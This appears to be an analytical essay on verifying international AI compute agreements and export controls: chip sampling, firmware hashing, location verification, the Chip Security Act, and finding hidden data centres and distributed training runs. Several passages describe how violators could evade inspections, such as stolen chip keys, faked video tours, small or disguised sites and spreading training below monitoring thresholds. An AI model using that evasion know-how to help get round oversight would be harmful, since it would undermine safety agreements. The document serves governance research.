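Suppose a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors test *n* chips at random. Each test has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is present, so the probability of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap with 300 tests. This works about as well for a stock of a million chips as for one of 10,000. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, enough to train GPT-4. Inspectors would need about 3,000 tests to have the same chance of detecting that 1,000 chips were missing from a stock of a million.

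The formula assumes that a test always exposes a substitute. If it does so only with probability *q*, the chance of finding at least one gap falls to 1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ. With *q* at 10%, the 300 tests have a 26% chance of finding a gap instead of 95%. If the test cannot distinguish a real chip from a substitute, *q* is zero and no number of tests will find a gap. The table shows how many tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

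| Share of chips missing | Test always exposes a substitute | Exposes half of substitutes | Exposes one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |

An inspectorate with few staff should therefore usually do a small number of good tests. Running a program on 300 chips achieves as much as reading the labels on 3,000 if label checks catch only one substitute in ten.

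Some missing chips will have innocent explanations. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year. A sample of 300 chips from a year-old list would therefore include one or two that the owner had legitimately replaced. One missing chip proves little unless the owner must record replacements and keep the failed chips for inspection.

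Inspectors can also find gaps sooner by spreading the same number of tests over the year. If 1% of the chips are missing and inspectors test 300 once a year, the delay formula used earlier gives a mean detection delay of 6.6 months. If they test 25 chips each month, each check has only a 22% chance of finding a missing chip, but the mean delay falls to 4 months. However, they have to travel twelve times a year instead of once.

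### Checking without a visit

Instead of sending inspectors to data centres, BIS could require owners to send in randomly selected chips, a scheme Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Owners already have procedures for replacing failed chips, and BIS could lend them replacements. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise fake chips, so the scheme might start in a few countries, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

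Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. This is fairly weak evidence for any single chip, because a flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes only hours. But a smuggler would have to pull chips out of a working cluster in China and get them back across the border every time a request came, without knowing which chips BIS would ask for next.

Inspectors can also direct a live video tour, telling staff which rack to open or asking them to hold up a code. These requests make it harder to pass off an old recording as live. Software that generates fake video in real time could defeat this check, and Avellar and Grunewald rate video checks below physical visits.

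Fixed cameras and seals can show whether anything has changed since inspectors last visited. The IAEA puts cameras in containers that reveal tampering, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that each camera in a data centre should be in view of another. Each camera would sign its footage with its own key to prove where the footage came from. A laser system developed for nuclear sites could also detect movement around the racks, so that a cheat would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once. Seals on racks or servers are cheaper, but they reveal an opening only when an inspector next checks them, while a live camera can reveal a removal the same day.

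### Shavit's scheme for checking what chips have done

Verifying an agreement that limits training requires checking what owners have run on their chips, as well as counting the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to do both, and much of the later work builds on it.

While a model trains, each chip's memory holds part of it. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) would copy that part into the owner's storage. It would also save a hash, a short code that in practice matches only that copy. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including its data and settings.

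Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for physical tampering and read their hashes. The owner would have to show which training run produced each hash, and both sides would re-run parts of the record to confirm it. One chip with a hash that the owner cannot explain is enough to expose a forbidden run.

The number of chips to inspect follows the same logic as the sampling formula, except that *f* is now roughly the share of chips used in the run. If an owner has 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of exposing a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. Smaller runs are harder to find because they use fewer chips. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, inspectors would need to examine about 24,000 a year. Shavit's guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit.

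Shavit estimated that enforcing a worldwide limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP would require inspecting 232,000 chips a year, which would take 232 inspectors if each examined 1,000. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed a world stock equivalent to 30 million H100s, but the stock is likely to reach the equivalent of around 50 million by the end of 2026, which would raise the requirement to about 390 inspectors. With that larger stock, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement would require about 3,900.

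Detecting a run within 30 days after it ends is too late to prevent it. Shavit proposes testing chips on a rolling basis and looking for runs that have reached only a fraction of the limit. Catching a run a fifth of the way to the limit requires about five times as many tests.

Shavit presented the scheme as a set of open problems rather than a finished design. For example, firmware can't yet reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. A government could also spread a forbidden run across several companies, each contributing too few chips for inspectors to notice. Inspectors could counter this by treating all the companies as one owner, but that would require many more tests.

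### What is ready and what needs research

Later studies broadly agree on which checks could start soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that states could begin physical inspections immediately if they let inspectors into their data centres. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Most of the other mechanisms it reviews need years of research.

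*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check how an owner uses thousands of chips over several months. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. These need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state whose staff are loyal or afraid. The other three rely on security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Without substantial further research, a determined state could probably get around all three.

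*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is somewhat more optimistic, even though it makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Verifying rules on AI development in data centres could take a few years of serious effort, partly because states would have to build and install special verification hardware.

Another option is to limit what declared chips can do, so that inspectors have less to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests wiring chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to users but not the updates that chips must exchange in a large training run. At 40% of full speed, a group of 128 H100s would take more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. This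 setup needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check it without seeing the owner's code. They would still have to make sure nobody rewired the chips between visits.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Some of the more mature ones work well only when the owner cooperates. For example, software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy in tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

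### How a chip reports its location

Location verification checks where a chip is with a measurement instead of a visit. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular method. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply took. The message has to be unpredictable, or someone could prepare signed replies in advance and store them on a computer near the server.

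No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives one millisecond after the message is sent, the chip is at most 150 km away. Internet signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, so the limit over fibre is about 100 km. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act describes a trusted device placed close to the chips, whose replies would be expected within 10 microseconds. A reply that fast would put a chip within 1.5 km of the device.

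A fast reply proves that the key is near, but a slow one is inconclusive because congestion or the owner can delay the signal. Owners who want to show that their chips are in Malaysia therefore need a landmark close enough for a fast reply.

The accuracy of location reports depends mostly on how many landmarks there are. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives an accuracy range of about 10 to 1,000 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test with 167 landmarks, which placed one Nvidia chip within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. In an area with more landmarks, the test located a B200 to within 44 km.

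An error of 270 km would matter in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, but not in Kuala Lumpur, which is well over 1,000 km from China. GPS is far more precise, but IAPS points out that someone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment, and a chip inside a data centre may not receive them at all.

The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about 5% of BIS's fiscal 2026 budget, and Avellar and Grunewald expect the chip makers to run the servers.

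### Tampering and silence

A verifier might estimate a chip's distance from typical internet delays, which are lengthened by indirect routes and queues. A smuggler can try to make a distant chip seem closer by using a private fibre line, which avoids much of that delay. The verifier can rule this out by using the physical limit on signal speed instead, but then needs more landmarks to get an equally precise answer.

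A private line can't help a smuggler if the key stays in China, because the signal still has to travel there and back. Stealing the key would be more effective, since a small computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Shanghai. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose instead to identify each chip by tiny variations in its hardware, and their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A smuggler could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements.

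Shavit expects that determined owners will eventually defeat the protections on chips they hold, but that most attacks will leave physical damage. Inspectors could find this damage by examining a sample of chips. Location reports and visits therefore work better together, and inspectors can use the reports to decide where to go first.

Many chips will not send location reports. A chip cannot report while it is in a box or a warehouse, so smugglers can divert it in transit before its first report. A chip may also fail to report because it has broken or its owner has switched it off. A missing report is useful evidence only if a rule sets a deadline for the first report and limits the time between later ones.

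Such a deadline could have made a large difference in the Supermicro case. If BIS had required a first report within 30 days of delivery, reports from the servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by about mid-June, two months before the seller's audit and six months before the Commerce Department's inspection. Labels and a hair dryer would not have been enough to hide the diversion, because the smugglers would also have needed working keys from thousands of chips.

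### Knowing that a chip has gone

An overdue report would still not have stopped the servers already in China. *5G CATS* (2026) criticises existing location schemes for only reporting whether a chip is in a permitted region and leaving any action to the exporter, the regulator or inspectors. It proposes adding a separate security chip that uses 5G networks to check an AI chip's location and can act against the AI chip if it is in the wrong place.

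CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their operating licence. If licences lasted 30 days, a cluster of 10,000 diverted H100e could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP before it stopped, less than half of Berg and Ho's estimate for GPT-4. As a less drastic response, IAPS suggests limiting some of a chip's functions, such as the speed of its connections to other chips, until the owner explains where the chip is.

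An off switch creates risks because a hostile government or a hacker who gained control of it could disable hospitals' and companies' computing along with the smugglers'. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Under an agreement between rivals, this would protect each side but also let either side delay the response.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

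Nvidia once resisted location checks but now requires them of some customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Researchers had already demonstrated a basic form of location checking on H100s.

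Nvidia then built location checks into its own Fleet Intelligence software, which was optional at first. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia will require its customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use it. The software can track chips' locations for US government audits. The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, but not a data centre company in California such as RiCloud AI. It also leaves Nvidia, which profits from the sales, in charge of much of the evidence.

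The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro charges, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The committee's version did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. It allowed some existing business practices to count as security mechanisms and let the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

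Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises two parts of the committee's text. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted wording supports both criticisms. First, the text lets the Commerce Department choose "periodic on-site audits" as the mechanism without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which could give owners time to prepare. Second, the deadlines are long. Commerce would have a year to require a basic mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have two years to assess better mechanisms and up to two more to require them.

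If the bill became law in December 2026 with those deadlines, basic checks might not begin until December 2027, and better ones might not begin until the end of 2030. If smuggling continued at the rate of Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, another 480,000 H100e would reach China in the year before basic checks began.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved. Eastland reports that the last senator whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The text had changed little. The defence bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration had discussed the three bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them,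 according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill could shorten the detection delay without any change to the chips, but the House has not yet passed it.

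### Objections from industry and China

The commercial objection is that tracking will drive buyers to other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the three bills with the controls on American satellites that he voted for in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

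The satellite case is a fair warning about broad licensing rules but a weaker argument against location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that these checks would let BIS approve more exports, because it would no longer have to choose between blocking a whole country and tolerating smuggling there. Huawei's growth in China is also weak evidence of what buyers in Malaysia or Brazil would do if their Nvidia chips had to report which country they were in.

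Chinese officials have treated tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The location schemes that IAPS describes would reveal only a chip's approximate position, not its data, but a Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm that the firmware does nothing else. An international agreement would have to let both sides examine the design. It would also have to get Huawei to put comparable features in its own chips, which American law cannot require.

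### Why chips already sold set the pace

Many existing chips can run basic location checks with only a software update. More advanced mechanisms, such as tamper-proof licences and meters that count a chip's operations, need new hardware. CNAS estimates that leading chip companies could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to 4 years. Ansari, citing the same research, adds about 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, so a programme started at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

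CNAS proposes a staged rollout to make use of the waiting time. Companies would first install simple licences through firmware updates, then make chips that show evidence of tampering, and finally make chips that resist it. Chips that show evidence of tampering would already be useful wherever inspectors can visit.

Deployment takes so long because a new mechanism doesn't cover chips already in data centres. Ansari's four years are close to Epoch AI's median of 3.9 years for how long a leading chip stays in use for frontier training. Owners could retrofit some older chips with external monitoring devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that researchers could design and test these devices in less than two years. But inspectors can verify the retrofit only on chips they can find, so smuggled chips would probably be the last to get the devices.

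If every chip made from January 2027 had the new mechanism and the world's computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, older chips would provide 40% of that capacity after one year, 16% after two and 2.5% after four. But a violator needs a certain amount of compute, whatever share of the total that is. One per cent of the 50 million H100e in the world at the end of 2026 is 500,000 H100e, which could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, four times Berg and Ho's estimate for Grok 3.

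Starting later makes this problem larger. If the new hardware were not ready until mid-2028, the earliest date in the CNAS estimate, about 200 million H100e would lack it at the same growth rate.

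## Finding undeclared data centres

Sampling and location reports work only on chips that inspectors know about. A state that wanted to break an agreement would probably leave some chips off its declaration and run them in a building it had never reported. Inspectors could try to account for every chip that manufacturers have made and ask where the missing ones went. They could also search for the building, using satellite images, electricity records and informants.

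### Accounting for every chip

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory use Epoch AI's data to ask how much computing power could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It assigned another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

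Many of the untraced chips are probably not hidden. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says only that there is no definitive breakdown of these other owners, who may include ordinary cloud firms and universities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of the untraced chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, because a million chips is five times as many as Colossus had after xAI doubled it.

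A chip with a known owner can also be in the wrong place. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and outside analysts, and it tracks who owns a chip rather than who uses it. In the Supermicro case, the sales records would have listed a company in Southeast Asia as the servers' owner even after the servers had allegedly gone to China.

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so five sets of records would cover most of it. The last third would take much more work. Accounts of the whole stock would also have to be extremely precise, because a cluster of 10,000 chips is only 0.05% of the total of 20.2 million. If owners replace 0.45% of their chips each year, as at the supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite, inspectors would also need to know what happened to the roughly 90,000 chips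 that leave service annually.

How soon the accounts reveal a gap depends on who keeps them. Public estimates can lag by months because companies usually report quarterly. A registry that required buyers to confirm each delivery could reveal a missing shipment within weeks, perhaps before anyone switched on the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests also collecting records from other data centre suppliers. A large order for cooling equipment that matched no declared building would be suspicious even before the chips arrived.

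### Watching a site being built

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and measured the fans, which gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

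Construction can be visible long before any of this equipment arrives. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from 3 May 2024 showed two fenced construction yards and some storage units. The developer, Khazna, announced the project more than five months later, on 15 October. A free satellite image from the day before the announcement showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground. Khazna later said it would complete the first phase in December 2026, 31 months after the first signs of work appeared.

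The images were also more reliable than the company's announcements. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel does not seem to have been nearly complete until August. Under an agreement, inspectors could use images to check a state's declared construction schedule without entering the site.

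However, the analyst already knew where to look. Someone without that knowledge would have seen two construction yards near a housing development in the May 2024 image. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction but poor for finding data centres from scratch. It considers automated searches still mostly conceptual, partly because data centres can resemble other industrial buildings.

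Epoch AI gets around this problem by starting with news reports, company announcements, permits and social media. For example, a New York Times report led its researchers to Madison County, Mississippi, where they found freshly cleared land and then recognised Amazon's buildings from their resemblance to ones in Indiana. A secret project would leave fewer leads, and searching without them would be expensive for anyone who had to buy the images. One set of commercial images of all of China would cost roughly $144 million at about $15 per square kilometre, the low end of the prices in the Federation's study. Governments with their own satellites would not have to pay this, but they would still need to analyse the images.

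A violator may also avoid most of the visible construction by using an existing building. xAI put Colossus in an existing factory, so it did not need to clear land, but the added substations, generators and cooling equipment were visible from above.

Thermal images can show the heat from a data centre's chips, but only after the violator has started using them. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, launched its second satellite in March 2026, and it can distinguish features 3.5 metres across. DataCentreNews UK reports the company's claims that it can take images day and night and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

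The table gives rough timings for a newly built site, based on these examples and the construction times for lawful projects.

| Signal | Earliest useful moment | What searchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Missing delivery in a chip registry | Within weeks of the delivery date | Reports from chip makers and buyers |
| Cleared land and foundations | One to two years before opening | Satellite images and a reason to look there |
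| Cooling equipment, generators, substation | Months before opening | High-resolution images |
| Unusual electricity use | After the chips start running | Records from the power company |
| Heat | After the chips start running | Thermal images |
| Tip from an informant | At any stage, or never | A person who knows and is willing to talk |

### How small a site can be and still show

Koopmanschap and Barten consider unhidden sites mostly detectable above about 10,000 H100e, which corresponds to a power draw of around 10 megawatts. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

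They base this mainly on cooling. A site of 10,000 H100e fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a large set of towers stands out.

A site of 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site of 100 H100e fits inside a 12-metre container, and its air conditioning could resemble the packaged units that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

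The main test behind the 10-megawatt figure comes from Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 published a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure rests on a single analysis, that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

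Recognising data centres in a sample is also easier than finding one in a whole country, because even a low error rate produces many false alarms when a search covers so many buildings. Suppose a country has a million commercial buildings and a program wrongly flags one in a thousand. Inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings. At the 20 challenge inspections a year in MIRI's draft, visiting them all would take 50 years, so inspectors would need other evidence to shorten the list first.

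Open-source researchers have so far located only part of the world's compute. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which identified facilities held 15% of the 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI has since expanded its search and estimates that its database covered 45% of global AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and does not try to find everything, so neither figure is a detection rate. But it acknowledges that many sites under 100 megawatts may be missing, while Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites a tenth of that size mostly detectable.

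Some large data centres also lack the usual signs. According to Epoch AI, a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

Better chips let a violator do more computing at a site of the same visible size. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e but draws only about 1.4 times as much power as an H100, so a site that could power 10,000 H100s could instead power B200s equivalent to about 17,500 H100e. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If an agreement defined detectable sites in H100e, its parties would therefore need to revise the figure regularly.

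### Electricity records

Electricity records can reveal a data centre that looks ordinary from above. AI data centres often draw nearly the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Scher and colleagues argue in MIRI's draft that states could share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. Inspectors could visit any building that used an unusual amount of power.

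However, smelters, paper mills, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines and other data centres can also draw constant power. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A 10-megawatt load can therefore give inspectors a reason to look at a building, but does not show that it contains AI chips. A 0.1-megawatt site is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

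Power companies also have to cooperate. If the government that oversees them is the suspected violator, it can withhold or alter their records. But another state can collect satellite images without permission.

### Deliberate concealment

The estimates above mostly assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites of up to 100,000 H100e, although they think one that large would be difficult to hide. They give no example of a known hidden site that large, and they call the evidence on concealment highly uncertain. Their finding limits how confident inspectors can be, but it is not an estimate of how many hidden sites exist.

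Researchers disagree about whether the largest projects can be hidden. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, says that frontier-scale data centres cannot be hidden because they use too much space and power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it feasible for a state to covertly set up hundreds of megawatts for training spread over several sites. It notes that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts. Some states can therefore supply power outside the public grid, but they would still have to get rid of the heat and keep the builders quiet.

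Searchers can combine methods that fail for different reasons. A building with disguised cooling may still appear in electricity records, and an underground site may produce vibrations that nearby seismic sensors can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these sensors useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country, because someone has to place them close to the site.

Informants can help inspectors find a data centre regardless of what the building looks like. A large site needs builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might report it. A smaller site employs fewer people, so it has fewer potential informants. Inspectors can also monitor where AI researchers work.

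### Limits in draft agreements

The size of site that searchers need to find depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set limits on computing. MIRI's is the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets a limit of 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would both ban runs above 10²⁷ and regulate those above 10²⁵.

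The table shows how many H100e running at 40% of full speed could reach each ban's threshold. The last column gives the smallest cluster that each draft would license or monitor, with the limits on processing speed converted to H100e.

| Draft | Banned above | H100e needed in 100 days | H100e needed in a year | Licensing or monitoring starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 80 | 16 H100e |
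| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 800 | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 79,000 | 100 H100e |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 79,000 | 1,000 H100e |

A ban at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP therefore requires inspectors to find sites that are too small to recognise reliably from outside. At 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator in a hurry needs a site that would be very hard to hide, but one willing to wait a year needs only 79,000 H100e, and a site that size might be concealed. The longer wait gives searchers more time, which helps only if they have some chance of noticing the site.

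In all three drafts that have licensing and monitoring rules, the rules start far below the visible range. They can still be useful when an informant comes forward. If every cluster above 16 H100e must be declared, an informant only has to report two or three undeclared servers to reveal a violation, and nobody has to prove what the servers were computing. But the rule does little to deter a state that expects no informant.

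*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also cap how fast a single system may run, at about 10,000 and 100,000 H100e respectively. These caps are high enough that searchers would have a reasonable chance of seeing a violation if nobody concealed it.

### Training spread over many sites

A violator may not need to build a large site. In distributed training, separate groups of chips work longer on their own between exchanges of results, so they can use slower connections. Rahman asks whether this would let a developer exceed the limits in proposed agreements while keeping every site below the 16 H100e at which monitoring starts in MIRI's draft.

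Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator that estimates how much useful training such a network could do. It starts with the total computation and subtracts losses from infrequent communication, compressed data and differences between the sites' copies of the model. It applies a further penalty if the sites' small size limits the developer to a model too small for the amount of computation. Rahman assumes consumer-grade internet connections and allows up to two years for training, though six-month runs also exceed the relevant limits.

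The simulator suggests that $1.6 million of hardware could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, after losses from distribution. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take $31 million of hardware, and reaching 10²⁶ would take about $3.8 billion. At 10²⁵ FLOP, distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one place. A company would normally want to avoid that extra cost, but a government could easily afford it.

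Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed limit and produce models as capable as current frontier models, but the results do not fully support this. The largest case in the main results is 10²⁶ FLOP, and two of the drafts above set their bans at 10²⁷. After the penalty for model size, the $3.8 billion network produces a model only about as good as one trained efficiently in a single place with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is Berg and Ho's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Rahman considers this penalty too large for modest cases, because developers often choose smaller models to make them cheaper to run.

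The results at large scale are also extrapolations. The largest published run using these methods took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half of MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then extended them to up to 250 times as many. The finding is therefore fairly convincing at 10²⁴ FLOP but much less certain at 10²⁶.

Spreading chips over many sites makes each one harder to see but means more people could expose the operation. If each site independently had a 1% chance of producing a tip in a year, 100 sites would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Finding one site could also lead investigators to others. Since newer training methods can continue after losing some sites, Rahman recommends inspecting the suspected sites together rather than one at a time.

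Rahman rates whistleblower programmes highly effective against private developers but weak against states, because a foreign programme has trouble reaching people inside a state's project. Rahman rates a chip registry with location verification high against private developers and medium against states. Restricting internet speeds or monitoring traffic would do little to stop a state. Rahman also proposes that MIRI's draft count a cluster's memory as well as its speed, because chips with a lot of memory make distributed training easier. By the simulator's estimate, this would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP model by about half and require around five times as many sites for the same quality.

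### Why track chips rather than buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that inspectors should focus on chips because searching for buildings is unreliable. Their example is a training run spread over 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, which they consider too little to reveal it. A state could still afford the run if distributing it raised the cost by 30%.

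They also argue that a search for data centres would be too broad. AI accounted for less than 20% of data centre power use in the 2024 estimate they cite, although the share has probably grown since. Many data centres contain no AI chips, and some of these run classified government networks that states would not want foreigners to inspect. Tracking chips would involve fewer sensitive buildings unrelated to AI.

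Finally, fewer than 20 factories make the processors, so inspectors can follow chips from production instead of trying to find them later. The Huawei dies show a weakness in this plan, because they came from TSMC, whose factories are among the easiest points in the supply chain to monitor. Inspectors therefore need to confirm where chips end up as well as count them at the factory.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend monitoring data centre construction, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable between rival states. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring and finding hidden ones. They consider finding hidden chips the hardest, because the other two tasks remain feasible at much smaller cluster sizes. They still don't recommend putting most research into detection, because progress on the other two may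 be easier.

If inspectors could track every new chip, they would only have to search for chips that a state had hidden before the agreement began. The hidden stock could not grow, but the state could do more with it as algorithms improved. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, a task that needs 10,000 H100e today would need about 1,000 in two years. A violator could then run the task at a site that looks like a supermarket instead of one that satellites would probably reveal.

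## Whether a slow regime can still work

Inspectors may need years to find a hidden cluster that a state can assemble in months. That delay makes violations hard to prevent, but the rules may still be useful. A violator may end up with too few chips to catch up with anyone, or may never start because it expects punishment later. Some governments also want only to slow a rival down, which rules can do even if some violations succeed.

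### A hidden project that stays far behind

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario describing what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of chip production, locate existing chips and move them into data centres that each side can audit. AI companies keep improving their systems at a pace both governments accept. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI roughly matches the best human experts, so researchers can work out how to make more capable systems safe. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

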